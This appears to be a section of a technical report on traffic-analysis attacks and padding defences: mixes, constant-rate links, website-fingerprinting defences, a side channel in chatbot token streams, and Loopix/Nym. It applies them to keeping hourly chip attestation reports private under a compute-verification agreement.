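Even a mix that handles every batch perfectly can leak information over many batches, through a long-term intersection attack. Suppose Alice uses an email mix and usually writes to the same few people. An eavesdropper notes who receives mail after she has sent something and who receives it when she has been silent. One batch shows very little, but over hundreds of batches, her correspondents appear among the recipients after she sends mail more often than chance would explain.

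In the simplest statistical version, which Mathewson and Dingledine describe before extending it, each batch contains b messages and one of them is from Alice. Let O be the average share of each batch that goes to each recipient, u the pattern of everyone else's mail, and v the pattern of Alice's. Then

O ≈ [ v + (b − 1)u ] / b, so v ≈ bO − (b − 1)u.

The attacker can estimate u from batches that contain none of Alice's messages. Mathewson and Dingledine showed in simulations that the attack also works against pool mixes and networks of several mixes, though it takes longer. *Meet the Family of Statistical Disclosure Attacks* (2019) introduces two variants of the attack that outperform earlier ones on threshold mixes.

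If Alice sends the same number of messages in every round, the eavesdropper never sees the network without her and so has no baseline for comparison. But this defence requires her to be online almost all the time. Mathewson and Dingledine simulated a network with 65,536 possible recipients, in which Alice wrote to 32 of them and other people sent about 125 messages a round. Whenever Alice was online, she sent exactly two messages a round, including dummies. Where delays in the mix varied little, the attack still succeeded when she was online 99% of the time. An attacker who had watched the network before Alice joined could easily identify her recipients even if she was never offline.

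Registered chips are more exposed than Alice in some respects. They keep the same identity for years, and an hourly schedule gives the Verifier 8,760 batches a year to compare. The Verifier also knows which chips are absent from each batch, because it has to check the batch against the closed list to find missing reports.

An invented example shows roughly how long this takes. Suppose that each shuffled report also includes whether its chip is training a model, and that the number of "training" reports from 1,000 chips varies from hour to hour with a standard deviation of 10. The Verifier compares the average with and without a particular chip. To detect a difference of one report at two standard errors, it needs about 400 hours in which the chip is absent. If the chip is down 1% of the time, collecting those hours takes about four and a half years. But an eight-chip machine that goes down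 as a unit changes the count by up to eight, and about six hours of absence are then enough, which at 1% downtime takes less than a month. The real times would be longer because jobs last many hours, so successive batches resemble one another.

Splitting the site among several mixes would make the attack easier. *Provable Mixing Properties of Parallel Mixnets Revisited* (2026) explains that in a network of parallel mixes, each message is hidden only among those that share its server in that round. With ten mixes of 100 chips each, the count in each group would vary about a third as much, and a single chip would be exposed after 40 hours of absence instead of 400 hours. Email networks accept this weaker protection because one server cannot carry all their traffic. One server could handle a data centre's 1,000 short reports an hour, so the site could use a single mix.

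Lasting pseudonyms would be even worse. Chaum proposed a roster of them, which would let the Verifier confirm that a report came from a registered chip without knowing which one. But Mathewson and Dingledine point out that an attacker then only has to link each sender to a pseudonym, which is easier than finding the sender's correspondents. If chip 17 breaks down on the day reports under pseudonym 412 stop, that one outage may be enough for the Verifier to link the two and attribute every past and future report under that pseudonym to chip 17. To prevent this, chips would need to use a new pseudonym for each interval or leave names out of the sealed reports.

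One remedy is to make every batch contain exactly the same senders. *Anonymity Mixes as (Partial) Assembly Queues* (2019) models a mix that keeps a separate queue for each sender and, once k queues have a message waiting, releases one from each. If k equals the number of chips, every batch includes every chip, so no one can compare batches with and without a particular chip, but the mix stops if any chip fails to report. A simpler remedy is to put less in the reports. If they contain only verdicts and every chip passes, chip 17's absence changes 1,000 passes to 999 and reveals nothing about its work.

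### Shuffled verdicts or one combined result

The Prover could send the Verifier all 1,000 verdicts in shuffled order, or add them up and send only the total. If each message contains only a pass or fail verdict, the Verifier learns nearly the same thing either way. As Cheu and colleagues explain, anyone who knows the sum of a set of shuffled one-bit messages could produce an equally convincing shuffled set, so the messages reveal only the sum. If a shuffled batch contains three failures, the Verifier learns only that three of the 1,000 verdicts were failures.

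This holds only if the messages are identical apart from the verdict. If each report also gives the compute used in the past hour, 800 equal figures in a shuffled batch would reveal a job on 800 chips. The total of these figures would show only how much computing the site had done.

A single "all passed" message reveals less than a count, but one false failure is enough to prevent it. Suppose each chip wrongly reports a failure once in 10,000 hours. A site with 1,000 chips would then have at least one false failure in about 9.5% of hours, or 68 hours a month, and the Verifier would soon stop taking the signal seriously. With a count, the agreement could allow up to three failures an hour. If the faults were independent, false failures would exceed that limit about once in 30 years. Up to three chips could be used to break the rules unnoticed, but this matters little if the agreement is aimed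 at training runs on hundreds of chips.

Cheu and colleagues also show how to add noise to the count so that it reveals almost nothing about any one participant. Each participant sends a random bit instead of the true one with probability p, which is roughly log(1/δ)/(ε²n) for n participants. The parameter ε limits how much one participant's answer can change the odds of any result, and δ allows for a small chance that the limit fails. With 1,000 chips, ε = 0.9 and δ = one in a million, about 17 chips would send random verdicts each hour, producing eight or nine false failures. This noise would conceal a small violation, though it works well for surveys, where nobody needs to find one unusual answer.

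Someone also has to calculate the total. Under DAP, each device splits its report between two servers, called aggregators, so that neither can read it alone. The individual values stay private if at least one aggregator is honest, but the total is correct only if both are honest, because either can change it by any amount. If the Prover ran one aggregator and the Verifier the other, the Prover's secrets would be safe but the Verifier could not rely on the total. A verifiable shuffle avoids this because the Verifier counts the verdicts itself. The alternative is a counting device that both sides have inspected, similar to the computer behind the Mayak barrier.

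A combined result hides the size of the fleet from an outside observer without any dummy reports. A site with 1,000 chips and a site with 100,000 would each send one short message an hour.

The two methods differ most after a failure. Carpent, ElDefrawy and colleagues, in *LIghtweight Swarm Attestation*, classify the results of checking a large group of devices by how much information the checker receives: one bit for the whole group, a count, a list of the devices that passed, or that list with a map of the devices' connections. They note that one bit may not be enough when the owner needs to find and repair an infected device quickly. A Verifier that has to show which chip broke an agreement may also need more than one bit.

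| Sent each hour for 1,000 chips | What the Verifier learns | How it traces one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Signed verdicts | The result for each chip | Reads the signature |
| Shuffled verdicts | The number of failures | Asks the mix to reveal the origin of one verdict |
| A count | The number of failures | Inspects the chips or asks for smaller totals |
| "All passed" or "not all passed" | Whether any chip failed | The same, without knowing how many to look for |

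Chaum's paper includes a way to trace a single item. Each mix reveals the random string it removed from that item, and anyone can then use the string to encrypt the output again and see which input it matches. For a failing verdict, the matching input would carry the chip's signature, and the other 999 verdicts would stay anonymous. The Prover's mix would have to keep the strings for as long as the Verifier might ask for them, and the agreement would have to treat a refusal to reveal one as a breach.

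The Verifier cannot tell from a bad combined result which chip failed. It could ask for separate results from each half of the site, then from each half of the failing half, and so on, which would find a single failing chip among 1,000 in ten steps. DAP forbids reusing old reports for this search because each report may count towards only one total, since overlapping totals could expose individual values. With new reports every hour, the search would take ten hours and would work only if the chip kept failing. The Prover could instead have every chip store its signed verdicts on site for inspectors to open after a failure, which would preserve the evidence but require a visit.

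## Padded links and web traffic: fixed intervals and fixed sizes

A mix hides which chip sent which report, but anyone watching the cable outside can still see how much traffic leaves the site and when. One defence is to keep the link transmitting at a constant rate, sending filler whenever no real message is waiting. In 1964 the engineer Paul Baran suggested hiding the load on a secure network by sending dummy traffic between fictitious users. Later researchers built and measured constant-rate links and found leaks that the theory had not predicted.

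### Padding one link or the whole route

*TARANET* (Chen, Barrera and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two ways of adding filler. In link padding, the device at one end of a cable adds filler and the device at the other end removes it. If a report travels from a data centre to the Verifier through a relay, the data centre's gateway adds filler to the first cable, and the relay removes it and adds its own to the second. Anyone watching either cable sees a steady stream, but the relay can tell filler from real traffic, and so can anyone who has broken into it.

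In end-to-end padding, the original sender makes the dummies, which look the same as real messages to every relay, so a compromised relay learns much less. Chen and colleagues discuss an existing scheme in which the dummies carry instructions on when relays should drop them, so the stream changes along the route. This scheme doesn't fully hide the timing of the real traffic, and an attacker can defeat it by measuring how densely the packets arrive.

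The TARANET system has the sender transmit at a fixed rate and every relay keep to that rate on its outgoing link. Lost packets are the main difficulty, because a relay that receives too few cannot make replacements without the sender's keys. The sender therefore includes some packets that split into two valid ones at a chosen relay, which builds up a reserve there. The prototype forwarded over 50 gigabits a second on ordinary hardware.

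Link padding, the simpler method, is usually enough for chip reports, because the route is short and the Prover can run the sending gateway itself. It also avoids the problem of forged dummies. Filler from a gateway carries no chip's signature, so it cannot stand in for a missing report, and the receiving device discards it before the Verifier counts anything.

### Timing errors in a constant stream

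Fu, Graham and colleagues (2003), in *On Effectiveness of Link Padding for Statistical Traffic Analysis Attacks*, tested link padding with two Linux computers as gateways. Real packets waited in a queue at the first gateway. Every 10 milliseconds a timer went off, and the gateway sent either the next packet in the queue or a dummy. All packets were the same size, and the experimenters assumed perfect encryption. The cable therefore always carried 100 packets a second, whether the real traffic was 10 packets a second or 40. The eavesdropper had to work out which of the two rates was in use. Both were equally likely, so a guess would be right half the time.

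The eavesdropper was assumed to have a copy of the gateway, and so could record the intervals between packets at each rate and learn how they differed. The average interval was useless because it was the same at both rates. The variance of the intervals identified the rate almost every time from a sample of 1,000 intervals, which takes ten seconds to collect. So did their entropy, which measures how widely they are spread over the bars of a histogram.

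The cause was inside the gateway, where the network card interrupted the processor whenever a real packet arrived, and this could delay the timer very slightly. More real traffic therefore made the intervals slightly more irregular. The computers ran a version of Linux designed for precise timing, and tests on standard Linux led to the same conclusion.

Distance and other traffic weakened the signal but did not remove it. In *Analytical and Empirical Analysis of Countermeasures to Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Fu, Graham and colleagues, 2003), the team added competing traffic at a router between the gateways. With the shared link 40% full, the entropy test was still right about 70% of the time. On the Texas A&M University campus network, detection stayed high for almost all of a 24-hour trial. The team then sent the padded stream from Ohio State University to Texas A&M, through more than 15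 routers. An eavesdropper at the far end was right more than 65% of the time in quiet periods, such as 2 a.m.

Fu and colleagues explain these results with the ratio of the two variances:

r = (σ<sub>T</sub>² + σ<sub>net</sub>² + σ<sub>high</sub>²) / (σ<sub>T</sub>² + σ<sub>net</sub>² + σ<sub>low</sub>²)

Here σ<sub>T</sub>² is the variance that the designer deliberately gives the timer, σ<sub>net</sub>² comes from congestion along the route, and the last term in each line is the disturbance inside the gateway at the high or low rate. An eavesdropper who measures the variance of n intervals is right with a probability of about

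1 − C/(n − 1),

and never less than 50%. C depends only on r, and for r close to 1 their formula gives roughly C = 4/(r − 1)². If the variances differ by 10%, the eavesdropper needs about 44,000 intervals to be right 99% of the time. If they differ by 1%, the number rises to about four million.

With a constant timer, σ<sub>T</sub> is zero and the gateway's small disturbances dominate the ratio. The remedy is to randomize the intervals, which adds the same large number to the ratio's top and bottom. In the first paper, each interval was drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 10 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 2, cut off at 1 and 19. An eavesdropper using any of the three statistics then did little better than guessing. The second paper calculates that with a standard deviation of 1 millisecond, the eavesdropper would need more than 10<sup>11</sup> intervals for 99% accuracy. At 100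 packets a second, collecting them would take over 30 years. Doubling the timer's standard deviation multiplies the required sample by about 16.

Hourly chip reports produce intervals far more slowly, so an onlooker would need six weeks to collect 1,000 intervals from one chip. But a site with 1,000 chips produces that many every hour, and a large training run might disturb all the chips' reporting in the same way. The danger is greatest if the processor that prepares the reports also works on the training run.

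Random intervals are an awkward remedy here, because a reporting device that chooses its own sending times can hide messages in them. The two sides could prevent this by generating the intervals from a shared random seed, but the Verifier could then subtract the planned intervals from the observed ones and recover the disturbances, so the remedy would work only against outsiders. A separate release clock avoids this conflict if it runs on hardware that does nothing else, unlike the timer in Fu's gateways, which shared a processor with the traffic it was supposed to hide.

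### BuFLO and the problem of total length

Most later tests of constant-rate padding concern web browsing. A person can hide the address of a website by sending all traffic through an encrypted tunnel or through Tor, a network of volunteer relays. Someone watching the connection can still record the size, direction and timing of the packets and compare them with recordings of known sites, which is called website fingerprinting. Researchers usually test this in a "closed world", where the victim visits one site from a fixed list and the attacker, who has recordings of them all, guesses which.

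Dyer, Coull and colleagues (2012) tested seven attacks against nine defences in *Peek-a-Boo, I Still See You*. Most of the defences added filler to individual packets. Even against the most effective defence, the best attack picked the right site out of 128 in 82% of cases, while guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time. An attack that used only the total number of bytes sent in each direction was right 41% of the time. An attacker can still count packets when they are all padded to the same length.

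The team then simulated a deliberately wasteful defence called BuFLO, for Buffered Fixed-Length Obfuscation. It has three settings: a packet size d, an interval ρ and a minimum duration τ. Each end of the connection would follow the same steps:

1. Every ρ milliseconds, take up to d bytes from the queue of waiting data.
2. If fewer than d bytes are waiting, fill the rest of the packet with junk that the receiver can recognise and discard.
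3. Send the packet.
4. Stop once the page has finished loading and at least τ milliseconds have passed.

A hypothetical example shows the weakness in the last step. Suppose d is 1,000 bytes, ρ is 20 milliseconds and τ is ten seconds, so the link carries 50 kilobytes a second. Pages of 100 and 400 kilobytes both finish within ten seconds, so BuFLO adds filler until each has produced exactly 500 packets. Pages of 900 and 1,300 kilobytes take 18 and 26 seconds, and BuFLO stops as soon as they are complete. An observer who counts 900 or 1,300 packets can work out the page's size to within 1,000 bytes, so these two pages get almost no protection. They also need almost no filler, while the smallest page needs four times its own size.

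In the simulations, the attacker still identified 27% of visits when BuFLO failed to hide total time and total bytes. Reducing this to 5% required more than 400% extra traffic.

Cai, Nithyanand and Johnson (2014), in *New Approaches to Website Fingerprinting Defenses*, show how much the total alone can reveal. Suppose that a victim is equally likely to visit any of n sites, and that the defence pads them to k different totals. If n<sub>b</sub> sites share the total b, the attacker sees that total with probability n<sub>b</sub>/n and then guesses correctly with probability 1/n<sub>b</sub>. Adding up over all the totals gives

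Σ<sub>b</sub> (n<sub>b</sub>/n) × (1/n<sub>b</sub>) = k/n.

With 128 sites and eight possible totals, the attacker is right 6.25% of the time. To reduce this to pure guessing, the defence would have to pad every site to the size of the largest one.

This is an average, so it can hide a very exposed website. If one website is so large that no other shares its padded total, the attacker recognises it every time. A data centre's biggest training run would be exposed in the same way if its reports started and stopped with the job, because padding the individual reports would not hide the run's length.

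### CS-BuFLO and Tamaraw

Cai and colleagues added a practical version of BuFLO, called Congestion-Sensitive BuFLO (CS-BuFLO), to software for encrypted tunnels. It sends packets of 600 bytes. To counter the attack that Fu's team had found, it draws each interval at random between zero and twice the target average. It also adjusts its speed to the website, which saves traffic and time but could reveal something about the site. To limit this leak, it changes speed only when the amount of data sent passes a power of two, bases the new speed on the median of recent intervals, and rounds the result to a power of two.

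After the page has loaded, CS-BuFLO keeps sending junk to disguise the total size. One option is to continue until the total, including junk, reaches a power of two. There are only 21 such totals between one kilobyte and one gigabyte, so many pages have to share each one. A second option, which sends less junk, rounds the size of the real data up to a power of two and stops when the total reaches a multiple of that number. If a page contains 400 kilobytes and the link has already carried 700 kilobytes of junk, the second option stops at 1,536 kilobytes, a multiple of 512, while the first continues to 2,048.

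The team tested the system on popular websites, loading each one 20 times. The main test covered 120 sites and used the stricter rule for traffic from the user and the lower-overhead rule for traffic from the server. An attack developed by Andriy Panchenko and colleagues, which uses packet lengths, their order and total bytes, was right 23.4% of the time. The DLSVM attack, which compares whole sequences of packets, was right 28.9% of the time, so the often-quoted lower figure somewhat overstates the defence's protection. The overhead was 180%, and pages took about 3.4 times as long to load.

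Cai, Nithyanand and colleagues (2014) proposed a further version, called Tamaraw, in *A Systematic Approach to Developing and Evaluating Website Fingerprinting Defenses*. It pads the total traffic to a multiple of a fixed amount, and treats incoming and outgoing traffic separately because a browser receives far more than it sends. Testing a defense against existing attacks shows only what today's attackers can do, so the paper calculates how often an ideal attacker would succeed. This attacker can tell two sites apart unless they produce exactly the same sequence of packets.

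| Defence | Sites | Attack | Correct guesses | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted tunnel only | 120 | Panchenko | 86.5% | 13% |
| Tor | 120 | DLSVM | 77.4% | 25% |
| BuFLO, no minimum duration (simulated) | 128 | Panchenko | 27.3% | 94% |
| BuFLO, long minimum duration (simulated) | 128 | Panchenko | 5.1% | 419% |
| CS-BuFLO | 120 | Panchenko | 23.4% | 180% |
| CS-BuFLO | 120 | DLSVM | 28.9% | 180% |
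| BuFLO | 800 | Ideal attacker | 41.5% | 199% |
| Tamaraw, lighter setting | 800 | Ideal attacker | 3.4% | 199% |
| Tamaraw, heavier setting | 800 | Ideal attacker | 0.4% | 687% |

The rows come from experiments with different sites and methods, so small differences mean little. But BuFLO did far worse against the ideal attacker than in some of the simulations with real attacks, even though the ideal attacker had a longer list of sites to tell apart, which normally makes the task harder. A defence that looks strong against known attacks may therefore fail against a better one.

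*The One-Page Setting* argues that the usual experiments make the attacker's task too hard by involving many pages at once, and that researchers should instead test whether an attacker can recognise a single page. Tamaraw and two other defences, Decoy and Front, have since failed this stricter test. The result fits the arithmetic above. About 27 different totals would produce a 3.4% success rate on 800 sites, and a page that shares its total with very few others is easy to recognise.

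An outside observer of a data centre also wants to answer a single question, such as whether a large training run is under way. That is closer to recognising one web page than to choosing among 800. When Dyer and colleagues reduced their list to two sites, the attack that used only total bytes was right 98% of the time. Low accuracy on a long list of websites is therefore weak evidence that the same padding would protect a data centre.

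### Padding that never delays real data

BuFLO and its successors hold data until the next slot, which slows down browsing. Tor's developers want to avoid that delay, so several teams have looked for defences that send real data immediately and only add dummy packets around it.

*Toward an Efficient Website Fingerprinting Defense* (Juarez, Imani and colleagues, 2015) adapts an earlier method called adaptive padding. Web traffic comes in bursts, and the gaps between them help an attacker recognise the page. After each real packet, the paper's system, WTF-PAD, picks a random waiting time based on the usual gaps between bursts. If another real packet arrives before the time runs out, WTF-PAD forwards it immediately and picks a new waiting time. Otherwise it sends a dummy packet and begins a fake burst, with short intervals copied from real ones. It ends the fake burst at random or when real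 data arrives.

In a closed-world test, WTF-PAD reduced the accuracy of the best attack then available from 91% to 20%, with less than 60% extra traffic and no added delay. It fills unusually long gaps with dummy packets, but it cannot spread out an unusually dense burst. Hiding such a burst without delaying it requires adding traffic everywhere else.

An attack called Deep Fingerprinting, which uses a neural network, later defeated WTF-PAD, according to *DeTorrent* (Holland, Oh and colleagues, 2023). The paper's own defence, also called DeTorrent, trains two neural networks against each other. One schedules the dummy traffic, while the other tries to identify the website. DeTorrent reduced the accuracy of a more recent attack from 93.4% to 31.9%, but increased traffic by 98.9%.

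In newer results, a defence called Chameleon held four leading attacks below 27% accuracy, according to a research digest from Lantern, which develops anti-censorship software. Chameleon increased traffic by 131% and slowed pages by about 15%, compared with 198% and 37% for an updated form of Tamaraw. The digest also describes attacks built with knowledge of the defence they target, which reached over 90% accuracy in one set of tests. Some of the defences they overcame had withstood attackers who only retrained their classifiers on padded traffic.

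It is disputed how much this matters to ordinary users. The Tor Project's *A Critique of Website Traffic Fingerprinting Attacks* (2013) questioned whether attackers could repeat laboratory results in real conditions, where people visit any site they like and keep several pages open, and said minimal defences would probably be enough. The Tor Project's *Sponsor2 2019 outcomes* reports that by 2019 the project had nevertheless built a framework for adding cover traffic without delaying real data, and had used it to deploy defences on the live network.

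A treaty has less room for trial and error than a browser. The parties might keep the same reporting hardware for a decade, and an intelligence service can record padded traffic now and analyse it later with a better classifier. Chip reports therefore need padding that makes busy and idle sites produce the same sequence of messages, so that even a better classifier could not tell them apart. Holding each report until its scheduled slot delays the Verifier's evidence, but this matters less than delaying a web page that someone is waiting to read.

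### What chatbot traffic revealed

The same leaks have appeared in AI services. A chatbot writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and most services send each token to the user as soon as it is ready. The usual web encryption hides the text but adds only a small, fixed amount to its length, so a longer token makes a longer packet.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could pick out conversations on one sensitive topic. They used a language model to generate 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, and sent each version up to 100 times to each of 28 models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained three kinds of classifier on the sizes and timings of the encrypted replies, holding back some phrasings of the target question for the final test.

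Each classifier's score combines the share of target conversations it found with the share of its alarms that were correct, and 100% is perfect. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. Sizes generally revealed more than timing. For Mistral Large, a classifier that used only sizes scored 100%, while the best one that used only timing scored 64.3%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sent about 18 tokens at a time, timing alone gave a higher score (83.4%) than size alone (78.5%). Sending tokens in groups obscures the individual token lengths but leaves the pauses between groups visible.

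A real eavesdropper would be looking for a rare topic among many harmless conversations, so McDonald and Bar Or estimated the results for one target conversation for every 10,000 others. For 17 models, the eavesdropper could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations without any false alarms. They extrapolated these figures from a much smaller test, and real traffic is messier. But the classifiers improved steadily with more training data, and an eavesdropper who can watch the same person for months has more than one chance to detect the topic.

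They also tested three defences. The first adds a random amount of text to each message. On Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini, this lowered the score only from 97.5% to 92.9%, although they thought an attack was probably no longer practical with current techniques. Random padding doesn't change the timing of messages, and its effect on size tends to average out over many messages. If an answer has 400 tokens, each sent in its own message with 0 to 31 extra bytes, the padding adds up to about 6,200 bytes, with a standard deviation of only 185. An observer can subtract the 6,200 and still distinguish an answer of 1,600 bytes from one of 2,600.

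Token batching collects several tokens before sending them. In simulations, groups of five removed most of the risk for most of the models tested, but the score for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini fell only from 98.2% to 94.8%, and the two researchers could not explain why. Batching also did not reliably protect the services that already used it. Alibaba's Qwen models sent 4.4 tokens at a time on average, and the classifiers still scored 99% on them.

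The third defence injects fake packets at random moments, with sizes resembling the real ones. It does not slow the chatbot, but it doubles or triples the traffic. Injection lowered the score of a classifier that used only sizes from 90.0% to 72.1% on Grok 3 Mini, and from 98.2% to 93.8% on GPT-4o mini. It did not change the timing-based score for Mistral Large. McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge that sending packets at a constant rate gives strong protection, but they did not test it because it would slow the delivery of tokens to users.

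The researchers began warning the providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft chose random padding, as the network company Cloudflare had done in 2024 after an earlier attack that used token lengths. Other providers declined to act or never replied. All the measurements predate the fixes. Most of the providers that acted chose a measure that added little overhead and did not slow replies, though more protective ones were available.

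Random padding would be a poor choice for chip reports too, and padding every report to the same fixed length would be better because it removes size differences completely. A training run that lasts three weeks produces about 500 hourly reports from each chip, all describing much the same state. If a busy chip's reports are consistently 20 bytes longer than an idle chip's, random filler of up to 31 bytes hides the difference in a single report, but an observer can still detect it by averaging all 500.

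### Small reports on a known schedule

Web traffic is hard to disguise efficiently because it is heavy, uneven and unpredictable. A page may need several megabytes within a second or two and then nothing for a minute. A constant rate high enough for the busy second wastes capacity for the rest of the minute, and a lower rate makes the user wait. Cai and colleagues calculated that a small amount of well-placed filler could make many websites look alike. They attribute the high overhead to having to add filler everywhere when the upcoming traffic is unknown.

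The designers of a reporting scheme know what traffic to expect because they decide it, so they can fix the length of a report and the time of each slot before the first chip is switched on. If every chip has exactly one genuine verdict to send in each slot, the reports need no dummies and never queue behind one another. This largely removes the main overheads that made BuFLO impractical for browsing.

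The total length also stops being a problem, because the stream of reports continues after a job ends, for as long as the chip is registered. An outside observer can still estimate the size of the fleet, unless the gateway also sends filler for chips that don't exist.

All the parties would have to pad their reports to the same lengths. Simon, Petrui and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing Information Leakage under Padding Constraints*, describe two servers, one with files of sizes 20, 22 and 24 and the other with files of sizes 21, 23 and 25. If each server pads its files only to sizes on its own list, an observer who sees a file of size 22 can't be sure which file it is but knows which server sent it. They recommend that all servers pad to one shared list. Similarly, if one manufacturer's chips sent reports of 1,500 bytes and another's sent reports of 1,480, an observer could count how many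 of each a country had installed.

Some messages will not fit the fixed schedule and size. After a failed verdict, the Verifier may want a detailed log, and sending a megabyte at once would reveal to anyone watching the cable that something had happened. The site could instead send the log in the spare room of its ordinary reports, as with a backlog of old verdicts. With 500 spare bytes in each hourly report, a single chip would need 2,000 hours, or 83 days, to send a megabyte. If the gateway spread the pieces over the reports of all 1,000 chips, the log would arrive in two hours.

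## Dummy messages at random times: Loopix and the limits on anonymity

A fixed schedule works only if every sender stays connected and sends on time. Data-centre hardware can do that, but people using phones and laptops cannot. Loopix, an anonymous messaging system from 2017, therefore lets senders transmit at random times and fills the gaps with dummy messages. Nym, a privacy network that grew out of Loopix, has since run the design on the open internet.

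### How Loopix works

*The Loopix Anonymity System* describes a design in which each client (the program on a user's device) keeps outgoing messages in a queue. At random moments the client sends the next message, or a dummy if the queue is empty. The gaps between these moments follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are very long. If the average gap is one minute, the chance of a gap longer than t minutes is e<sup>−t</sup>, which is 37% for one minute and 5% for three.

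The client also sends extra dummies, and "loops" that travel through the network and come back to it. It checks its queue λ<sub>P</sub> times a minute on average, and sends extra dummies at a rate λ<sub>D</sub> and loops at a rate λ<sub>L</sub>. All messages have the same length and encryption hides their type, so an eavesdropper sees one random stream at a rate of λ<sub>P</sub> + λ<sub>D</sub> + λ<sub>L</sub>, however much the user writes. This holds only while the client is online. Incoming mail waits at a provider, a server that hands over the same number of messages every time the client asks, adding dummies if there are too few.

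Each message passes through several relays between the two users' providers. The sender picks a separate random delay for each relay, again from an exponential distribution, and encrypts it so that only that relay can read it. With exponential delays, a message that has already waited ten minutes is no more likely to leave in the next minute than one that has just arrived. Every message inside a relay is therefore equally likely to leave next, much as in a pool mix but without rounds.

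Suppose that ten messages enter an empty relay and six leave. Six more arrive, making ten inside again, and then one leaves. To an eavesdropper, each of the six late arrivals has a 1/10 chance of being the message that just left. Each of the first ten has a 4/10 × 1/10, or 4%, chance, because only four of them were still inside and the eavesdropper doesn't know which four.

On average, a relay holds λ/μ messages, where λ is their arrival rate and 1/μ is the average delay. If 1,000 chips each sent a report about once an hour through a relay with an average delay of six minutes, the relay would hold about 100 reports at any time. A site with ten chips would need an average delay of ten hours to keep as many reports in the relay, unless it sent more dummies.

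The Loopix prototype ran on Amazon's cloud with 500 clients, four providers and six relays in three layers. A relay could handle more than 300 messages a second, although throughput began to fall behind demand at around 225. Processing added less than 1.5 milliseconds to the deliberate delays. With an average delay of half a second at each hop, messages took 1.93 seconds to arrive, with a standard deviation of 0.87 seconds. Capacity would not be an obstacle for chip reports, since 225 messages a second is enough for 810,000 chips reporting once an hour.

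### What Nym's deployment shows

Cao and Green (2026), in *Analysis and Attacks on the Reputation System of Nym*, observed Nym for a month in mid-2025, when it had 562 relays in 64 countries. It carries about three billion packets a day. According to Nym, under its default settings in 2026 each relay delays packets by an average of 15 milliseconds, and each client sends a packet about every 20 milliseconds and an extra dummy about every 200. A client that never disconnects therefore sends roughly one megabit a second, or over 300 gigabytes a month. By comparison, the example data centre with 1,000 chips needed 1.1 gigabytes a month to fill every hourly slot.

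The protection was modest for this much traffic. In *Website fingerprinting on Nym*, Jollès, Wicky and colleagues (2026) tested whether someone watching a user's own connection could tell which of 79 websites the user was visiting. On a score that counts both missed visits and wrong identifications, where 1 is a perfect attack, the attack reached 0.94 on Tor and 0.69 on Nym's live network. Pages on Nym took about 13 times as long to load as on an unprotected connection and needed about ten times as much data. On a small test network with stable links, the score rose to 0.87, so some of the live network's protection probably came from uneven routes and lost packets.

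By default, only the user's side of the connection sent at a steady random rate. Replies from websites entered the network as soon as they arrived, and their bursts stood out from the dummies. With all dummies switched off, raising the average delay at the relays from zero to 100 milliseconds raised the attack's score from 0.91 to 0.98, because the delay separated requests from replies and made loading times more consistent. Putting the web traffic inside Nym's constant stream lowered the score to 0.06 but used more bandwidth.

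A chip scheme could make the same mistake with traffic to the data centre. If the Verifier acknowledges each report on schedule but sends a burst of questions after a failed verdict, an outside observer can infer the failure from the burst. Acknowledgements, log requests and software updates would therefore need fixed slots and sizes too.

An eavesdropper who can watch both ends of a route may also try to match the traffic going in with the traffic coming out. *MixMatch* (Oldenburg, Juarez and colleagues, 2024) found that mix networks' defences, especially dummies, greatly weakened the matching methods developed for Tor, and then proposed better methods. According to a post in *Traffic confirmation against Nym*, a thread on Nym's forum, a later study by Oldenburg's team matched almost 100% of pairs. A reply notes that the study recommended adjustable delays, which Nym introduced in 2026.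 *Are we collaborative yet?* (2026) argues that Nym's usual delays are probably too short to stop the most sophisticated attacks.

This weakness matters less for chip reports, because everyone already knows the reports go from the data centre to the Verifier. The Prover wants to hide what the chips are doing, and steady sending is the part of Loopix that helps with that. Delays at relays would only help hide from the Verifier which chip sent which report, and a timed mix can do that with a definite deadline.

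### The anonymity trilemma

Loopix lets its users trade delay against dummy traffic. Das, Meiser and colleagues (2017) proved in *Anonymity Trilemma* that a system of the kind they studied can have at most two of strong anonymity, low delay and little extra traffic.

In the simplest version of the argument, time is divided into rounds and N users each send one real message, taking turns in random order. An eavesdropper sees a message arrive and has narrowed its sender down to two users, A and B. Every message arrives within ℓ rounds, so if A transmitted something in the last ℓ rounds and B did not, A must be the sender. The real sender is hidden only if the other user also transmitted in that period.

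Let β be the average number of dummies that each user sends per round. In ℓ rounds, all the users together send about ℓ real messages and βNℓ dummies. Even if these are spread as usefully as possible over the N − 1 users who did not send the message in question, the chance that the other suspect transmitted is at most ℓ(1 + βN)/(N − 1). This gives

δ ≥ 1 − min( 1, ℓ(1 + βN)/(N − 1) )

where δ is the eavesdropper's advantage. At δ = 0 the eavesdropper can only guess, and at δ = 1 the eavesdropper is always right. In between, the chance of naming the right suspect is (1 + δ)/2.

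Suppose a site has 1,000 chips and each round lasts one minute. Each chip sends a real report every 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours), which is plausible for event-driven reporting, and a dummy every 100 minutes on average, so β = 0.01. If every report must arrive within ten minutes, the fraction is 10 × 11/999, or 0.11. The advantage δ is then at least 0.89, and the eavesdropper picks the right chip at least 94% of the time, even though the site sends ten dummies for each real report.

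Designers can bring the bound down to zero by letting reports take up to 91 minutes, or by keeping the ten-minute limit and having each chip send a dummy about every ten minutes. The second option means roughly 100 dummies for each real report. That ratio would be unworkable for a video call, but with reports of 1,500 bytes it comes to about 6.5 gigabytes a month for the whole site, so the trilemma is much easier to manage when messages are tiny.

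The bound depends on several assumptions:

- The eavesdropper can see every link, and can tell when the message in question reaches its recipient.
- There is a firm maximum delay. The formula applies to Loopix only if the designers cut off its longest random delays.
- Users decide independently when to send dummies. Das, Meiser and colleagues (2020), in *Comprehensive Anonymity Trilemma*, showed that users who coordinate can beat the original bound, but their subtitle concludes that coordination "is not enough".
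- The eavesdropper only watches. *SoK on Performance Bounds in Anonymous Communication* (2020) describes a more active attacker who drops a suspect's messages and checks whether the expected message still arrives.

The result also gives only a lower bound on the attacker's success, so a system with enough delay and dummy messages to bring that bound to zero may still leak information in some other way, as Fu's padded link did through its timer.

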